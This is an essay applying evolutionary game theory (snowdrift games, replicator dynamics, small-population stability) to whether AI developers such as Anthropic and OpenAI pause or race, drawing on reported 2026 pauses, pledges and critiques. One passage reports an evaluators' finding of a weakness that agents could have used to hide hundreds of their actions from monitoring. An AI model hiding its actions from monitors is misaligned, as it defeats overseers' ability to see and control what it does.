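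A company can also restrain one activity while racing in another. During OpenAI's September pause, its customers went on using its products. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while it delays pretraining. In September, Musk similarly distinguished research from release. He thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold what they had developed from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The number of restrainers therefore depends on whether one looks at research, training or release.

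Altman's pledge is the clearest case of copying, because he named Amodei's proposal and adopted it the same day. But he copied a commitment to let inspectors in, which slows a company much less than stopping a training run. OpenAI's pause began eight days later, after an incident of its own. In November the company responded to Anthropic's delay by proposing common rules.

Evidence that developers copy racing is harder to find, although most participants expect them to. No developer said in 2026 that it had sped up because a rival had. Anthropic's February change comes closest, since it made pausing depend on how far behind the competition was. The two Claude releases during OpenAI's pause look like racing, the best reply to a restrainer in a snowdrift game. But Anthropic must have trained both models well before September 20, so the timing is weak evidence of its motives.

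OpenAI's holds all followed its own incidents or test results. Anthropic's summer pause came after incidents at both companies, and Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If two companies slow down after the same event, one can appear to be imitating the other even though each might have slowed down on its own.

Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's November delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft in its share prospectus, filed on October 26.

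None of the developers said a law had required it to wait, though Zuckerberg cited liability for harm as one reason to be careful. Pressure from staff and the public is harder to rule out. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning about the race in the week before Amodei's September essay, and a colleague on Anthropic's safety team had left two weeks earlier. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, treats both the resignations and the cyber incidents as background to the call for restraint.

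### Why the record cannot identify a stable mix

If there were five developers and the drivers' game with r = 0.5 described them exactly, almost any number of restrainers among them would be consistent with the model. At the predicted restrainer share of 26 percent, a random group of five would have no restrainers 22 percent of the time, one 39 percent, two 27 percent, and three or more 12 percent.

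Inferring the long-run share of restrainers from the companies' behavior is just as weak. One restrainer among five companies is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a long-run share between 0.5 and 72 percent. Even that range assumes that the five decide independently, which is not true of companies that react to the same incidents. Another year of observation would add less evidence than it seems, because it would cover the same five companies, only with different AI models and rules.

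Confirming that the mix is stable would also require seeing the share of restrainers return to its earlier level after a disturbance, with the payoffs unchanged. But the disturbances in 2026 were incidents that changed what everybody believed about the payoffs. Nobody has measured b, so the model could be fitted afterwards to almost any number of restrainers.

### What restraint costs and who gains from it

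The loss from delaying is easier to estimate. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei saying that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few" means three, a six-week delay uses up about half of a typical lead, and OpenAI's 11 days used up about an eighth. These are upper estimates, since work that continues during a pause recovers some of the loss. OpenAI spoke of "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

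One benefit of OpenAI's September pause fits the snowdrift game well. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and told its maintainers. They released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Everyone who uses Brotli gains, including companies that never paused. Published safety techniques work the same way. One developer can produce them, and a second who repeats the work adds little.

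OpenAI's pause did not make the models that others were training less dangerous. A lone developer can therefore provide knowledge for everyone, but probably cannot slow the industry. The condition b > c is plausible only if the knowledge is worth more to the developer than the ground it loses to competitors, and if it needed the pause to obtain that knowledge. Anthropic's delay may partly meet the second requirement, since UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

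Restraint may also bring a developer gains that it does not share, such as recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zuckerberg expects customers to have a similar effect. In Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*, he predicts that any lab that neglects alignment (making its models do what people intend) will fall behind.

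Such private gains matter because imitation eliminates restraint when everybody plays in one group and shares every benefit. Suppose that restraint costs a developer c, and that careful customers and recruits are worth 2.5c in total, split equally among the restrainers. A lone restrainer then finishes 1.5c ahead of the racers, and two restrainers each finish 0.25c ahead. With three, each gains only 0.83c and falls behind. Developers that copied the most successful developer would go back and forth between two and three restrainers, whatever the total number of companies.

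That would be a stable mix in a single small group, much like the one in the yeast experiment. But the number of restrainers would depend on how much customers and recruits care about safety, not on how many restrainers the world needs. If the private gain exceeded c and did not shrink as more companies restrained, racing would disappear. In Amodei's account, rivals soon adopt whatever attracted the candidates, which suggests that the advantage of being the careful company wears off.

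### Who plays, and in how many games

The prediction varies widely with the number of developers, and sources count them differently. Berkowitz writes of four big labs, and Meta would make a fifth. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. At r = 0.5, the predicted share of restrainers in a large population falls from 67 percent with two developers to 26 percent with five, and to 13 percent if five Chinese developers are added. These figures would not apply even with the right N, because they assume a large population of developers, which does not exist.

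Whether the developers play one game depends on the payoff. A catastrophe that hit everyone would be a single shared outcome, but revenue comes from many markets that only partly overlap. International Business Times, for example, contrasts an agent that works inside a customer's business software with Grok, which is tied to the social network X. Rivals also do business with one another. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic sells its models through Google's cloud, among others, and is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity.

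These ties weaken the spite effect a little, because a company that earns money from its rival's growth gains less, relative to that rival, from an act that hurts them both. But the industry is still not a large population of separate groups, since the same companies compete in nearly every market.

AI developers are also unequal, whereas the basic model assumes identical players. Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safe practices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down can help only a firm that is ahead, and being ahead is also the condition that Anthropic attached to pausing in February. Differences that everyone can see allow developers to settle into fixed roles. The leader might wait because it has some lead to spare, or race because it has the most to win. Maynard Smith and Parker found that either convention can be stable, so inequality makes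 a random mix less likely but doesn't determine which developers will hold back.

The assumption that players are matched at random does not hold at all for AI developers. Each developer knows its opponents, remembers what they did and expects to meet them again, so it can make its own restraint depend on theirs. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same.

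### What developers can see and copy

Imitation requires players to see what others do and what they earn. Developers can watch each other's releases, prices and, increasingly, revenue, but they see little of how cautious the others are. OpenAI complained in November that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. It then published its models' progress on one measure of predictive ability, as a step towards a common metric.

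Announced pauses are also hard to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Embedded evaluators could change this, and they might also find that a developer's own information is incomplete. In a pilot review, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

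The benefits of restraint are even less visible, because a company can count the customers it lost during a delay but not the disasters the delay prevented. Developers that copy visible success will therefore tend to copy whatever raises revenue, even if restraint has the higher payoff once avoided harm is counted. The models omit this bias towards racing because they assume that players compare full payoffs.

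Stock prices might give a broader measure, since investors can take future risks into account. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week delay. But MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The rise doesn't prove that investors reward restraint, but it makes it hard to argue that they severely punished the delay.

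Replicator dynamics can also work through growth, entry and exit, without any copying. Anthropic, which investors consider successful, raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares. New developers appear, but few can afford to train a frontier model, and none of the leading companies went out of business in 2026. Staff can move more easily than companies can enter or leave the market. If cautious employees leave the companies that race, as the two Anthropic researchers did, the remaining staff may favour racing more. Selection would then act on opinions inside a company while the number of companies stayed the same.

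### Foresight, agreements and time

Players in the basic models react to what has already happened, while AI developers also plan around what they expect. Amodei based his September argument partly on what a swarm of agents might be able to do 6 to 12 months later. Foresight can encourage restraint, because a developer may act before a disaster happens. In a snowdrift game it can also discourage restraint, because a player can gain by committing early not to cooperate. A driver who throws away his shovel before the other arrives leaves the digging to the other driver, and a developer gains similarly by convincing its rivals that it will never slow down.

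Players who look ahead can also negotiate. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in releases to a caution flag in motor racing, when all drivers have to slow down together, but added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do so. In September, President Trump and leading US developers signed a voluntary accord that favoured outside scrutiny. By December, the companies still had no binding agreement to slow down.

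Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, and critics were already calling the September declarations a cartel. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, before any international agreement. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next one. Such a law would change the game for the companies it covers by removing the option to race.

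A conditional pledge such as Anthropic's offer in June is a weaker substitute. It resembles the model of Peña and colleagues in which cooperators give up nothing unless enough others join. Requiring everybody to join does no harm if the players are identical, because joining is then worthwhile for all of them or for none. But when companies are unequal, one that prefers to race can block the pledge for all. Tech Trenches objects to Anthropic's offer on these grounds, and Zuckerberg's reply in September suggests that Meta might be such a company.

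The last assumption is that the population has time to settle. Duffy and Hopkins's groups needed 50 or more rounds to sort, which would take over four years if developers reconsidered their pace every month. The population can settle much faster under best response. If one of six developers, chosen at random, reviewed its policy each month, a group that began with six restrainers would have only one left after about nine months on average.

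Even nine months is a long time in this industry. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. If capability is what matters to customers, the cost c roughly doubles, and the stable mix shifts before the industry has reached it.

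### The case for treating firms as an evolving population

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) pointed out that managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice will maximise profit. Some make profits anyway, by skill or by luck. Their firms survive, and others copy them. An economist can therefore predict which practices will spread without assuming that anyone has calculated correctly.

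This argument fits AI developers in some ways. They do not know how dangerous their next model will be, how much a delay will cost or what their rivals are doing. Several of their pauses in 2026 were to fix something that had gone wrong, which looks more like trial and error than following a plan.

Outside pressure may also matter more than anyone's intentions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the industry as a race for market share and investment, and argues that money determines how any new technology develops unless regulation changes the incentives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. If competition selects against restraint in this way, a chief executive's sincerity makes little difference, because a company that holds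 back too long loses the money and staff it needs to stay at the frontier.

Meta's leaders use the same argument to make the opposite forecast. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that people and businesses would move to better-aligned models if Meta did not build them. Alchian argued that profitable practices spread, but he did not specify which practices are profitable, so his reasoning is compatible with both forecasts. Customers can reward a model that follows their instructions, because they notice when it doesn't. They have much less reason to pay for a lower risk to everyone else, which is the risk that a restrainer in a snowdrift game is supposed to reduce.

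### The case against it

Edith Penrose (1952) replied to Alchian in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* that animals do not choose their inherited behaviour, but people in firms make deliberate decisions and can try to change the environment that is supposed to select them. In 2026, AI developers tried many times to change the payoffs instead of adapting to them. For example, Amodei drafted principles for a law, Hassabis proposed a standards body, and OpenAI suggested limits on how far AI should surpass people.

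The small number of companies makes the objection stronger. In a population of thousands, individual plans average out, but with five developers, one resignation or change of chief executive can alter the share of restrainers by 20 percentage points. A model of particular players with known positions, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, can represent a leader's choice to wait, while a model of population shares cannot because it doesn't identify a leader.

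Negotiation is the weaker part of this case so far, which suggests that players who can foresee a bad outcome and talk about it may still fail to prevent it. The leaders of four labs publicly agreed within a day but kept releasing products in the following weeks. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which pushes others to race too.

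But even if competition selects among AI developers, it won't necessarily sustain a mix of restrainers and racers. Mark Schaffer's *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) applied his idea of evolutionary stability in small populations to business. When a few firms share a market, the spite effect can favour one that expands beyond its most profitable size over one that maximises profit. A racer in a single group of developers is in the same position as the firm that expands too far. The more the market rewards relative success, the more likely it is to eliminate restrainers, unless they gain enough from customers, staff or investors to make up the difference.
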